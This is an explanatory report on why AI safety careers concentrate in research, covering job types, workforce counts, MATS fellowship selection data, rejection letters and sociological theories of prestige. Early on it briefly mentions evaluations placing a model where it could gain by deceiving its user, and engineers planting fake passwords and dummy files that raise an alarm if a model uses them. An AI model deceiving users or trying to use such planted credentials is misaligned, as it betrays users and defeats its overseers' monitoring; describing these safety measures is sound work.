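# Prestige and the concentration on research careers in AI safety

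## What work does AI safety consist of, and what does prestige mean here?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It covers technical research on AI systems, policy research and advocacy, and the work of organisations that train, fund and manage people in both areas. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025.

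Many people who want to work in AI safety aim for research jobs, but employers say managers, operators, grantmakers and founders are harder to find than researchers. Some people in the field blame prestige, saying that research brings respect and the other work does not. Whether they are right depends partly on what the other jobs involve and what "prestige" means.

### The jobs

Technical researchers study AI systems and look for ways to make them safer. A common task is an evaluation, in which the researcher puts a model into an artificial scenario, such as one where it could gain by deceiving its user, and records what it does. Policy researchers study the rules around AI. They might, for example, work out how liability law should apply to a company that builds a dangerous model. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists this approach among many that could reduce the danger.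 Both count as research roles here because their main product is new knowledge, but people often call policy research "non-technical", which makes it harder to count researchers.

Engineers build tools and safeguards. For example, they might plant fake passwords and dummy files in a model's workspace that set off an alarm if the model tries to use them. Security specialists protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Some of this work produces new knowledge and some is careful but routine engineering, so the line between research and other work is unclear.

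A research manager supervises and supports other people's projects, for instance by meeting a researcher every week to decide which experiment to run next and which to drop. The job requires technical understanding, but a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, according to Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of what people in the field have published about hiring.

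AI safety work also includes keeping organisations running and bringing new people in. Operations staff manage contracts, answer the shared mailbox and make sure salaries are paid. Grantmakers look for flaws in proposals and decide which projects to fund. Field-builders bring people and organisations into the field, for example by writing a course on AI risk and teaching it in an online seminar. Writers draw the boundaries between these categories differently. 80,000 Hours counts grantmaking, public communications and the management of researchers as field-building, while Żurek treats grantmaking as its own category and says that operations and field-building overlap a great deal.

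Advocates try to get decisions made. An advocate might take a draft bill to legislators' offices and seek support from both parties, which requires a sense of political timing and a willingness to compromise. Communicators explain the subject to people outside the field. They might record a podcast episode for listeners who have never thought about AI risk. Leaders found and run the organisations. A founder might plan a shared fund for independent researchers' computing costs, find out how much they need, make a trial round of grants, and then hire people to run the fund permanently.

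People in the field call many non-research staff "generalists". The term covers programme managers, operators and chiefs of staff (who help a senior leader with whatever needs doing). It is loose, since running a conference and running a payroll require quite different training.

That difference in training has led to a distinction between "hard" and "soft" operations, which Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, set out in a 2026 post announcing a training programme for generalists. Hard operations means finance, law, personnel and similar work. An experienced accountant can keep the books of an AI safety organisation without holding any view about AI, so employers can usually hire from outside the field. Soft operations means programme management, talent management (finding, placing and developing people) and general organisational work. For these roles, they argue,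 professional expertise matters less than commitment to reducing AI risk, which employers call mission alignment, and detailed knowledge of how the field works and what it lacks. For example, someone who runs a research fellowship has to choose which mentors to invite, and a competent outsider may not know whose research is worth a newcomer's time.

Żurek's rule of thumb is that nearly every operations job in a small organisation requires some familiarity with the field, while larger organisations have many posts, such as those in finance, that don't require it.

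All of this is the judgement of people who hire and train. Neither Kairos and Constellation nor Żurek compare how insiders and outsiders perform in the same soft job, which would be better evidence. Żurek also wrote that there are close to no pools of candidates with field-building experience outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, she explained that such people exist but that no obvious community gathers them for an employer to approach, which is a much weaker claim. A second reader still disagreed, writing that environmental, labour and religious movements have done this kind of organising for decades and that their organisers have their own networks. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is 130 years old and has around four million members. If that reader is right, organisations struggle to find candidates partly because of where they look.

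### How people get in

Researchers usually enter the field through a fellowship, a selective and typically paid training programme lasting weeks or months. MATS, one of the best known, pairs its fellows with established researchers. Kairos and Constellation describe a sequence that starts with an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, followed by technical training at ARENA, a mentored project through SPAR, then MATS, and finally a first junior research job.

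Fellows gain knowledge, and also evidence they can show employers. According to Żurek, a fellowship gives people context about the field and helps them prove their mission alignment, both of which employers look for but an ordinary CV doesn't show well. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, but this figure alone doesn't show how many would have done so anyway.

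Some fellowships are for other work. Tarbell trains journalists who cover AI, and the Astra Fellowship has a track for field-builders. But most programmes select strongly for research skills, and Żurek concludes that personal connections are a generalist's most promising way to a first job.

Many AI safety organisations grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its members are used to comparing careers by how much good each might do, and much of the argument about who should do what in AI safety takes place on its online forum. Żurek estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder that also has roots in the movement, probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money.

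### Prestige

Prestige here means the respect and deference that people freely give to those whose skill or work they admire. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which prestige can mean fame, rank or even a good salary. The definition comes from Henrich and Gil-White's *The evolution of prestige* (2001), which sets out to explain why people defer to others when nobody forces them to.

Henrich and Gil-White trace prestige to the way humans learn. People pick up much of what they know by copying others, and they learn more if they copy the right ones. Henrich and Gil-White argue that natural selection therefore favoured learners who could tell which of the people around them were most successful. Those learners then had a reason to ingratiate themselves with the people they had chosen, because someone who enjoys your company will let you stay close and watch for longer. Once this behaviour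 is common, a newcomer who cannot yet judge skill can see whom everyone else defers to and start by copying them.

A person who has just entered an unfamiliar field is in roughly that position. But the theory is about whom to copy, and the complaint about AI safety is about which job to take. For the theory to explain job choice, newcomers must notice that the people others admire are mostly researchers, and then infer that they should do research too. This would produce a prestige hierarchy, a shared ranking of kinds of work by the respect they bring. This extension of the theory is plausible but needs its own evidence.

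Henrich and Gil-White contrast prestige with dominance, which rests on force or the threat of force. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, a later study that uses their distinction, includes the threat of withholding resources under dominance. This makes grantmakers' prestige hard to judge, because applicants have a strong motive to defer to someone who controls their funding. Their deference is weak evidence that they admire grantmaking or would like to do it themselves, though a grantmaker can have both power and prestige.

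Pay is also distinct from prestige. According to 80,000 Hours, the median technical job pays more than the median field-building job, although many field-building organisations offer competitive salaries. An observer therefore cannot tell from the choice alone whether a graduate picked research for the respect, for the money, or because they like research.

The most important distinction here is between prestige and usefulness. The experiment in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* gives some support to a version of the idea that people admire the work that does the most good. Participants' prestige was a reliable sign of their skill in every condition except one, in which they had poor information about how successful others' choices were. In that condition, the link between skill and prestige was much weaker, and several low-skill participants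 gained significant prestige. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* had a less hopeful result. According to its full title, the hierarchies in these real groups were "unrelated to task-specific knowledge".

AI safety looks more like the condition with poor information. Nobody can observe how much a given paper, grant or conference lowered the chance of a catastrophe, so people have to base their admiration on something easier to see. But this is an analogy, and an experimental task is very different from a career. Both studies also measure individuals' skill or knowledge, and a researcher may deserve their prestige even if the field would gain more from another manager than from another researcher.

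Legibility is different from respect, though legible work may win respect more easily. A job is legible if an outsider can recognise it and judge it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of introductions at a party, where a technical researcher who studies the leading AI models will probably make more of an impression than someone who helps to organise an AI policy fellowship. The listener may simply not know what the organiser's job is, rather than think less of the organiser.

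### How many people do which work

Nobody has a reliable current count of the people working in AI safety. The most detailed count dates from September 2025, and its compiler estimated each organisation's staff numbers, largely from its website. The total was roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 620 at active technical organisations and 489 at non-technical ones, compared with an estimated 400 in 2022. 80,000 Hours cites this total but suspects it is too low, because it leaves out people whose employers do not explicitly present themselves as AI safety organisations. It estimates that a few thousand people now work on major risks from AI, though not all of them work on the risk that AI systems will seek power.

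Kairos and Constellation estimate that a few thousand people work in AI safety research and only a few hundred in the rest of the field. This appears to contradict a headcount of 620 technical and 489 non-technical workers.

Much of the difference comes from definitions. The headcount sorted whole organisations by subject, so everyone at a technical organisation counted as technical, including recruiters and office managers. MATS is on the technical list with 20 staff, although its business is running a fellowship. Similarly, everyone at a policy institute counted as non-technical, even if they did research all day. Kairos and Constellation counted people by the kind of job they do. A policy institute with 30 researchers and 10 other staff would add 40 people to the non-technical side of the headcount. Under the Kairos and Constellation method, it would add 30 researchers and 10 non-researchers.

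So the 489 can't be taken as the number of people outside research. Only about 80 of them work at organisations the compiler labelled as advocacy, and most of the rest are at organisations labelled "governance" or "research". The headcount is consistent with a few hundred non-research workers across the whole field.

The number of researchers is harder to reconcile, because even if all 1,100 people in the headcount did research, they would fall short of a few thousand. University researchers and company staff missing from the headcount could account for part of the difference. Kairos and Constellation may also have included people on research fellowships, who now number in the thousands each year. They don't explain how they reached their figures, which they gave in a post arguing for a new programme to train generalists.

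The headcount also has problems. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is listed with 10 people, put its technical staff at about 18. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research appears in the table twice.

Newer figures exist only for small parts of the field. Żurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety and together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. She found no good 2026 estimate for the whole field and listed one among the things someone should publish. For now, the evidence supports only a rough total of between one thousand and a few thousand people. Researchers probably outnumber everyone else, but the ratio of roughly ten to one implied by Kairos and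 Constellation is an informed guess.

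## How many people compete for research places?

In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, and 126 (5.7%) received an offer. These figures show strong demand for one fellowship. People often cite figures like these to show how many want a research career in AI safety, but they don't measure that directly, and they are even weaker evidence of how many could do research well.

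### Selection at MATS

The figures come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses, dated 10 May 2026, of the fellowship's applicants. It has no named author or publisher, but MATS or someone working for it almost certainly produced it, because it uses application records and mentors' evaluations that only MATS would hold, and its recommendations are for MATS's next selection round.

Applicants went through three stages, which MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes in detail. They first described their background and motivation and ticked the research tracks that interested them. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, which left 1,991 applicants. Language models then scored the remaining applications against written criteria. For the empirical track, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35% and soft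 skills 15%. This was the largest cut, and 804 people reached the third stage, where they applied to particular mentors. Mentors invited 519 of them to a work test or interview and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of those ranked and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 of the 126 accepted. It counts 1,059 people at the third stage rather than 804, so the counts for the middle of the process are less certain than those for the beginning and end.

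The offer rates below are calculated from the numbers for each track.

| Track | Applicants who chose it | Of these, received an offer | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

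The rows overlap because applicants could choose several tracks. The 2,203 applicants made 3,465 choices, and the offers in the five rows add up to 186 although only 126 people received one. If someone ticked both Empirical and Theory and got an offer from an empirical mentor, that offer is counted in both rows. So the 5.2% for Theory is the share of people who ticked Theory and got an offer in any track. It doesn't show how many theory places there were or how hard they were to get.

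These numbers don't support the conclusion MATS draws from them, that the Theory and Compute Infrastructure tracks had higher pass-through rates than Empirical at most stages. People who chose Compute Infrastructure did worst at the initial screen, were the least likely to reach the third stage and had the lowest offer rate. People who chose Theory did better than those who chose Empirical only when mentors ranked their candidates.

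Applications to MATS have grown unevenly. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, 878 for the seventh, 1,454 for the eighth, 1,296 for the ninth and 2,210 (including seven duplicates) for the tenth, in summer 2026. The latest increase, of about 70%, coincided with a change in how applications were reviewed. Each group of mentors had previously reviewed its own applicants, but in summer 2026 MATS reviewed everyone centrally and deliberately took in a large pool at the start. Some of the increase may therefore reflect an easier first step rather than more people wanting to do research.

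The acceptance rate also depends on which applicants are counted. A member of MATS's staff put the rate for summer 2025 at 4.3% of people who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Comparing the 4.3% with the 5.7% for 2026 could misleadingly suggest that MATS had become easier to get into. In summer 2022, when MATS first took open applications, it accepted 33% of applicants.

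### Who was good enough?

Some applicants may not be plausible researchers. If only the 189 people whom mentors ranked were good enough, MATS had 1.5 qualified candidates for each offer, which is far less competition than 17 or 18 to one.

But 189 is probably too low, because a mentor with two places has little reason to rank a tenth candidate, however good. The number who reached the third stage, 804, is probably too high, because MATS found that mentors hardly ever ranked those with the lowest scores. By this reasoning there were between 1.5 and 6 serious candidates per offer, provided the scoring didn't reject many good people earlier.

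For three earlier cohorts, MATS checked how well the information in people's applications predicted their mentors' later evaluations. It explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those evaluations. A standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors later rated them. Mentors could evaluate only the people MATS had admitted, and checking a test on a selected group usually makes it look weaker than it is. Even so, it seems likely that some rejected applicants would have done as well as some of those who got in.

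### The other fellowships

MATS is one of many programmes. Kairos and Constellation estimate that around 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programmes for other kinds of work will train around 300. That is roughly seven or eight research fellows for every fellow in other kinds of work.

They describe these figures as their own count and don't list the programmes or the number of places in each. They know the area well, having run training programmes for two years and talked to about 30 senior leaders, but they were also recruiting for a new non-research programme. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the same range of 2,000 to 2,500 without a separate calculation, so it shouldn't count as a second estimate. Żurek did search for policy and governance programmes herself. She found 15 to 20 and guessed that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds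 each year. Many of those people will be policy researchers, so the 2,000 to 2,500 are not all technical researchers.

Places also differ a great deal in what they offer, though each counts as one in the total. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pays no stipend, took about 300 people in one recent round, around three times as many as MATS. Its participants may spend some hours a week on a project alongside a degree. A participant in the Anthropic Fellows Program works for four months with a mentor from the company and has about $15,000 a month for computing.

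Applicant numbers for the other programmes are patchy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for 14 fellowships, an acceptance rate of 5.8%, with applications up 35% on the year before. The programme is for doctoral students, so its applicants are a much narrower group than those of MATS. Another research fellowship, with 129 fellows in seven cohorts, usually accepts about 3% of applicants, according to its organisers.

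Competition for the AI companies' programmes is harder to assess because there are no published applicant counts to compare with MATS's. More than 200 people have been Anthropic fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work at the company full-time, but its call for the next cohorts gives no number of applicants. OpenAI announced its pilot safety fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, before anyone had applied. Both programmes probably attract a lot of people because they offer a connection with a leading company.

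### Low acceptance rates on both sides

Żurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, citing research she had not yet published, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That rate can't be typical of research places, because filling even 2,000 places at 3% would take about 67,000 applications, 30 times as many as MATS received in its largest round. The very low rates must be mostly at small programmes, while larger ones such as MATS accept a greater share.

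A graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who have not yet started university, spent about 30 hours in 2025 looking into how people enter AI safety. The graduate put acceptance rates at research fellowships below 5%. Only three of the more than 20 full-time programmes were for people who didn't want to do research, and none of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants.

Training programmes for non-research work seem to reject an even larger share of applicants than research programmes do. This is a problem for the idea that non-research work is short of people simply because too few want to do it. Someone who would like to run fellowships or manage an organisation might be unable to find a place, rather than prefer a more admired career.

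However, an acceptance rate is weak evidence of how many people are interested. A programme with 10 places and 600 applicants would accept 1.7% of them, a much lower rate than MATS's, despite attracting only about a quarter as many people. The 2% figure could therefore occur even if research is far more popular, because non-research programmes may simply be tiny. Interest in other work may also be smaller than interest in research but still much greater than the number of places.

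It also matters whether applicants are suitable. Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, including at least a few policy and governance programmes that had plenty of applications. Extra places at those programmes would make no difference unless more applicants met the standard or the standard was lowered. If the same is true of programmes for operators and field-builders, a 2% acceptance rate may reflect a lack of suitable applicants as much as a lack of places. Counting the rejected applicants who had met the standard would help show whether it does. The MATS data roughly allow this for research, but nobody seems to have published such a count for a non-research programme.

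### From applications to people, and from places to jobs

Adding up applications exaggerates the number of applicants, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 100 people all apply to the same five fellowships, which have 10 places each. Each fellowship receives 10 applications per place and rejects 90% of them. But there are 50 places in total, so there are only two people per place. If nobody can take more than one place, half of the applicants will get in somewhere.

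Now suppose the 50 who missed out apply again the next year, along with 50 newcomers. The fellowships receive another 500 applications, making a total of 1,000 applications from 150 people over the two years.

Real applicants do behave something like this. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is one applicant's log of a season spent applying to several programmes. The MATS application alone took 22 hours: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. It didn't lead to an offer, but the applicant still recommends putting effort into the general form, because most fellowships ask similar questions and the answers can be reused with little change. After one good application, a few more take relatively little work.

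Some people also apply to the same programme more than once. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 of the programme's summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, said they had applied before. This suggests that the roughly 7,000 applications to the five most recent cohorts came from considerably fewer people.

There is no good estimate of how much the applicant lists of different fellowships overlap. Making one would require several organisations to compare their records. A shared database of rejected applicants is in development, according to *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants* (a study of rejection letters, last updated in September 2026), but it isn't public yet. Without an estimate of the overlap, an average of 17 applications per place across the field could mean three people per place or 12.

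Fellowship places are not jobs either. The field has somewhere between one thousand and a few thousand workers. If every one of this year's 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows were a new person looking for a permanent post, a field of one thousand would have to at least triple within a year to take them all, and a field of three thousand would have to grow by at least two-thirds. But some fellows are students who will go back to their degrees. Others do one fellowship after another, and someone who does SPAR in spring and MATS in summer is counted twice.

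People who do want a permanent post face a second competition. Żurek describes interviews that John Teichman of MATS held with hiring managers. Teichman concluded that organisations have too few experienced researchers to supervise beginners, so they pick people who can already work without much help. A field can therefore have thousands of applicants for research training while its organisations still struggle to hire the researchers they want.

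### After a rejection

The Non-Trivial graduate who collected the acceptance rates expected the next step to be fairly easy after getting into one selective programme, but spent six months reading careers advice and applying to "fellowship after fellowship without success". In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg reports a similar few months of mostly unsuccessful AI safety applications, after some success in getting short research jobs elsewhere. Each application meant reading through pages of mentors and projects.

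One reader thought the Non-Trivial graduate had aimed too high too soon. This reader wrote that people usually took an introductory course, tried the competitive paid fellowships in case one worked out, and then used less competitive unpaid programmes such as SPAR or AI Safety Camp to prepare for another attempt. Another reader replied that SPAR was no longer less competitive, which surprised the first reader because SPAR then had more than 80 projects. Even people who knew the field well disagreed about which programmes a beginner could realistically get into.

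Some in the field call people like these "bycatch", the fishing industry's word for animals caught by accident. Courses and outreach persuade people that AI safety matters, the fellowships then reject most of them, and nobody has planned what they should do next. When the Non-Trivial graduate raised this, one person answered that there wasn't room for everyone and that people could always earn to give, meaning take a well-paid job elsewhere and donate part of the salary.

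These accounts come from people who cared enough to write about it, so they can't show what is typical. Fellowships' rejection letters are a broader source, and *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants* compares letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all tell people to apply again. Nearly half recommend BlueDot, whose introductory courses many applicants to advanced fellowships will already have taken. A few are only a couple of sentences long and give no advice.

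The study mainly criticises organisations for often sending the same letter to people in very different situations. An applicant who narrowly missed out should probably try again. Someone with too little experience might need a course, and a policy specialist who applied to a technical fellowship might do better in another programme. Some applicants are unlikely to succeed even with more training. If all of them receive the same encouragement, the last group may waste a year on further applications, while someone who came close may give up because they don't know how close they were.

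Some programmes do more for rejected applicants. ML4Good, which runs introductory training, has seven versions of its rejection letter and invites people who are too experienced for the course to apply as teachers. MATS sent one candidate who reached its third stage detailed comments on their work test, though language models produced much of the feedback. Horizon, whose fellows work in US policy, invites its strongest rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

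It is unknown whether any of this keeps people in the field, because the study covers the letters and not what their recipients did afterwards. The best available evidence is MATS's data on returning applicants. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, a ratio of about 2.4. Among people who reached the third stage of the empirical selection, mentors ranked 25.9% and 14.6%, a ratio of about 1.8. The ratio is smaller at that stage because part of the returning applicants' advantage came from getting through the earlier cuts more often.

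Returning applicants may have learned more about AI safety or become better at filling in the form. They may also have been stronger from the start, because people who came close the first time have more reason to try again. The four cohorts before summer 2026 received about 4,800 applications, so even allowing for repeat applicants and those who got in, most of the people MATS had rejected were not among the 567 who returned. Some will have found another fellowship or a job in AI safety and others will have given up, but the MATS data can't show how many did each.

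## Does research carry more prestige than other work in the field?

Since at least 2018, people in and around AI safety have complained that researchers get more respect than their colleagues in other jobs. They were reporting impressions, often of effective altruism as a whole, where AI safety was one cause among several. But a senior researcher who has done a lot of hiring thinks leaders get the most respect.

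### The complaints

Kerry Vaughan, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, made the complaint in a Facebook comment in September 2018, speaking personally and not for the Centre. Another reader later copied the comment into the discussion of *Don't optimise for social status within the EA community* (2023), a forum post by freedomandutility.

Vaughan thought people could be "cool in EA" by keeping up with the movement's current consensus, working on whatever was newest and most fashionable, or having philosophical or technical skills. Since most people care about acceptance, they would try to become the kind of worker the community admired, even if they were better suited to something else. The movement also tended to value researchers more than people in other work, such as operations or earning to give. Vaughan warned against becoming "a community of 1,000 shitty AI Safety researchers"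 and wanted more praise for people who run events or keep an organisation's accounts. Vaughan's employer was promoting operations careers at the time, which gave Vaughan a professional reason to make this argument.

The comment mixes a ranking of causes with a ranking of jobs. AI safety was fashionable in 2018, as were biosecurity and "clean meat" (meat grown from animal cells). An accountant at an AI safety organisation might have gained respect for working on AI safety and lost some for being an accountant. So the warning about overcrowding in AI safety doesn't show that research outranked other jobs there. Only the remark about researchers and operations staff is relevant to that question.

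Vaughan also thought that fashions changed. Earlier ones had pushed people towards earning to give, research and movement building, but by 2018 Vaughan listed earning to give among the examples of undervalued work. Movement building is close to what people in AI safety now call field-building, and field-builders complain that they get too little respect. If Vaughan was right, a kind of work can lose prestige without becoming less useful.

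In 2023, freedomandutility listed four ways in which the respect given to work in effective altruism did not match its expected usefulness. Jobs at the movement's own organisations earned more respect than jobs elsewhere, which the writer considered the largest distortion. Work on the long-term future earned more respect than work on present problems, and philosophy earned more than technical research. Research roles also earned more respect than operations roles, except for operations jobs "right at the top of organisations".

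A commenter called Kaleem wanted to agree, but for each prestigious person who fitted at least three of the four patterns, Kaleem could name someone about as prestigious who fitted one or none. freedomandutility replied that the details weren't important, because people are irrational and some gap between status and usefulness should be expected. That doesn't help much here, because a community could just as easily give its managers too much respect and its researchers too little.

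Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, had the casual impression that status in the movement followed real-world impact quite closely. Miller pointed to people who publish influential books or research, appear on podcasts and influence policy, and couldn't think of anyone doing high-impact outreach who lacked matching status. But people whose good work has gone unnoticed are unlikely to come to mind, such as someone who kept a research institute solvent through a bad year and might have done as much good as a podcast guest. Still, several of Miller's examples are communicators, which counts against a simple ranking with research at the top.

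The comparison between research and lobbying comes from a reply to a post called *Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field*. The reader asked whether the title meant that people were softening their opinions to please outsiders, or that they were choosing research that looked good to their peers over work that would do more good. The reader's example of the second was doing ever more elaborate research on existential risk instead of "the boring grunt work of lobbying in D.C". Because the reader was asking a question, the reply shows only that someone found the idea believable.

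Prestige among peers differs from prestige among outsiders, because the same work can impress one group and put off the other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that safety researchers often publish first as preprints or on the online forum LessWrong, where colleagues respond quickly. Until recently, most academics considered research on aligning AI with human values "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. A researcher could therefore be well known within AI safety but have little standing in a university department. The complaints about prestige are mostly about the opinion of peers.

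Membership of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, is a formal mark of peers' esteem. Newcomers need the trust of existing members, which they can earn by posting a lot of good writing about alignment. A job in the field isn't enough, so an excellent programme manager who never writes about alignment has no obvious way in. But a forum for technical discussion has an ordinary reason to choose people who write well on technical subjects, so its selectiveness doesn't necessarily mean that members rank research above other work.

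MATS offers a better comparison, because its fellows and its staff have the same organisation's name on their CVs. Far more people want to be MATS fellows than it can take. But one participant in an online discussion about founders thought that working for MATS was less prestigious, because people in AI safety undervalue work that multiplies the efforts of others. The participant thought this made it harder for MATS to hire. If the participant is right, the difference in prestige comes from the kind of work, although a fellowship and a staff job also differ in length and in the skills they need.

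*AI safety undervalues founders* calls this pattern a "status gradient" that favours researchers and prolific writers. Its author, a founder and field-builder, acknowledges the conflict of interest. People who do undervalued work are well placed to notice a lack of respect, but they also have a reason to ask for more respect.

The head of a research organisation had less to gain from a remark in the same online discussion, admitting to being more motivated to do new intellectual work than was best for the organisation. This person also thought that status pressures in AI safety probably led to worse decisions, but didn't say that status was the reason for preferring intellectual work.

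### A ranking with leaders at the top

Rohin Shah gives the fullest contrary view in a comment that appears in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*. Shah, a research scientist on a Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence, was replying to the Non-Trivial graduate who had looked into how people enter the field. The graduate had cited a survey of leaders in effective altruism and concluded that the seven skills they most wanted all involved management or communications.

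Shah objected that leadership and government expertise are different from management and communications. He also thought it was often a mistake to look at careers in terms of status. If people insist on doing so, he wrote, "leadership / strategy" is probably the highest-status role in the AI safety community, and government and policy expertise ranks "pretty high as well". He agreed that management and communications rank lower than they should, given how much the leaders in the survey wanted them. He suspected this was mostly because technical people consistently undervalue those fields.

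Shah's view partly agrees with the complaints. Shah and freedomandutility both say that people at the top of organisations have high status. Vaughan and freedomandutility say that ordinary operations staff have less status than researchers, and Shah accepts that managers get too little respect. All three think research has more prestige than most of the work that supports it, but Shah disagrees with anyone who ranks it above everything else.

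Some of the disagreement may come from comparing people at different levels of seniority. A famous researcher gets more respect than an office manager, but the researcher is at the top of a career and the manager may be near the start of one. It would be fairer to compare a research lead with a head of operations, or a junior researcher with a junior programme manager. Of these writers, only freedomandutility takes seniority into account.

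Seniority might also explain how leaders can rank first while founders feel undervalued. A leader may have run a respected institute for five years, while a founder may have left a job last month to start an untested training programme. Founders who succeed become leaders and win respect, and those who fail drop out of the comparison. If so, the high standing of leadership is of little use to beginners, who can publish a first paper but can't apply for a junior post as a leader. Research could then be the most admired work open to newcomers even if Shah's ranking is right.

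Others in the field may not value government expertise as highly as he does. In the discussion of *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a commenter with a career in US government public health reported hearing from several people that former government staff were too rigid and "rule-bound" for AI safety, both in general conversations about moving into the field and in conversations about specific projects. People in AI safety may admire someone who can get a bill through Congress and still doubt that an experienced civil servant would suit a small, fast-moving organisation. Or they may respect government experience mainly in people they already know.

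The field's vocabulary may also make the expertise that other jobs need harder to recognise and respect. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing*, a forum post about recruiting generalists, complained that the field treats all non-technical work as "generalist" even though each role is its own specialisation. This fits Shah's suspicion that technical people underrate management because they misjudge what it contributes.

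### Purity and power

Sociologists have studied similar rankings in older professions. In 1981 Andrew Abbott proposed that professionals most respect colleagues whose work is purest, meaning that it draws on the profession's own knowledge and little else. For example, a lawyer who writes an appeal on a disputed point of law deals almost entirely with legal ideas, while a divorce lawyer also has to deal with clients' anger and domestic quarrels. On Abbott's account, other lawyers will tend to respect the appeal lawyer more, even if the divorce lawyer is just as skilled and does more good.

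Suppose that AI safety's core knowledge is an understanding of how AI systems become dangerous and how to prevent it. Someone who studies how a model acquires its goals works with that knowledge all day, while an operations manager spends much of the day on leases and visas. A lobbyist may know a lot about AI risk but has to bargain with people who care about other things. Abbott's theory therefore correctly predicts that research will rank above operations and lobbying, and that management and communications will rank low.

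The theory doesn't explain the prestige of leaders well. The head of an institute deals with budgets, donors and staff disputes, which the theory would count as very impure work, yet Shah ranks leadership first. The theory also has trouble explaining government expertise and freedomandutility's exception for senior operations jobs.

Liu (2020), in *Professional Impurities*, argues that Abbott's theory is too simple. Professionals often dislike "dirty work" but accept or even embrace it in practice, and some kinds of impurity raise their status while others threaten it. Liu discusses impurity in expertise, professional boundaries, clients, organisations and politics. Involvement in organisations and politics could explain the high standing of institute heads and government experts. But the revised theory makes a firm prediction only if someone specifies beforehand which impurities help. Otherwise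 it fits a high-ranking government expert and a low-ranking lobbyist equally well, although both work in politics.

A rival explanation is that professionals gain respect from the power of the people they serve. *Work and honor in the law* (2001) compared this idea with Abbott's, using judgements of prestige from a sample of Chicago lawyers. Both had some support. The lawyers respected work that was free of non-legal considerations, as Abbott would expect. They also respected lawyers who served large, wealthy organisations and looked down on service to individuals, especially those with little money or power.

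Closeness to power would help explain why an adviser to a government minister might have more prestige than someone who runs an introductory course for students. It doesn't easily explain the low standing of lobbyists, who also spend time with powerful people. Perhaps lobbyists have less prestige than advisers because they have to request meetings with ministers, whereas ministers seek out their advisers' opinions.

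Leaders may have high standing because many people admire skill at running an organisation. Some leaders were successful researchers first and may have kept the respect they earned then. Leaders also control jobs and money, so people may defer to them for the same reason applicants defer to grantmakers. A leader who rose through operations and never published would be a useful test, because their standing couldn't come from research. freedomandutility's exception suggests that such leaders do have high status, but it doesn't show whether that status comes from admiration or power.

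Abbott's theory was about rankings within a profession, and AI safety isn't quite one. Its accountants, programmers and lobbyists have different training, and an accountant may care more about the opinion of other accountants. The theory applies better to comparisons among researchers, where it seems to predict more prestige for theoretical work than for experiments that involve a lot of routine engineering. Yet MATS applicants chose the Empirical track about two and a half times as often as Theory. This suggests that purity isn't the main thing drawing people to particular kinds of research, but it doesn't refute Abbott, because applicants may have had the skills for only one track or thought that empirical work led to more jobs.

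Abbott's theory can also be made to fit any ranking by choosing the core knowledge after seeing the ranking. freedomandutility's claim that philosophy outranks technical research fits the theory well if the core of effective altruism is philosophical reasoning about how to do good, but counts against it if the core is technical.

### Can status explain everything?

Explanations that appeal to status often fit any career a person might choose, so they don't explain why she chose one over another. If a graduate becomes a researcher, someone can say that she wanted the respect researchers get. If she goes into operations instead, perhaps she wanted people to admire her modesty, and if she joins a bank, perhaps she cared about her status among bankers. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that writers on such forums treat "status" as a magic word, without defining it or giving evidence.

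The reader worried most about the idea that people avoid talking about status because they look better when they seem to act for other reasons. On that view, both talking about status and staying quiet about it are evidence that people care about it.

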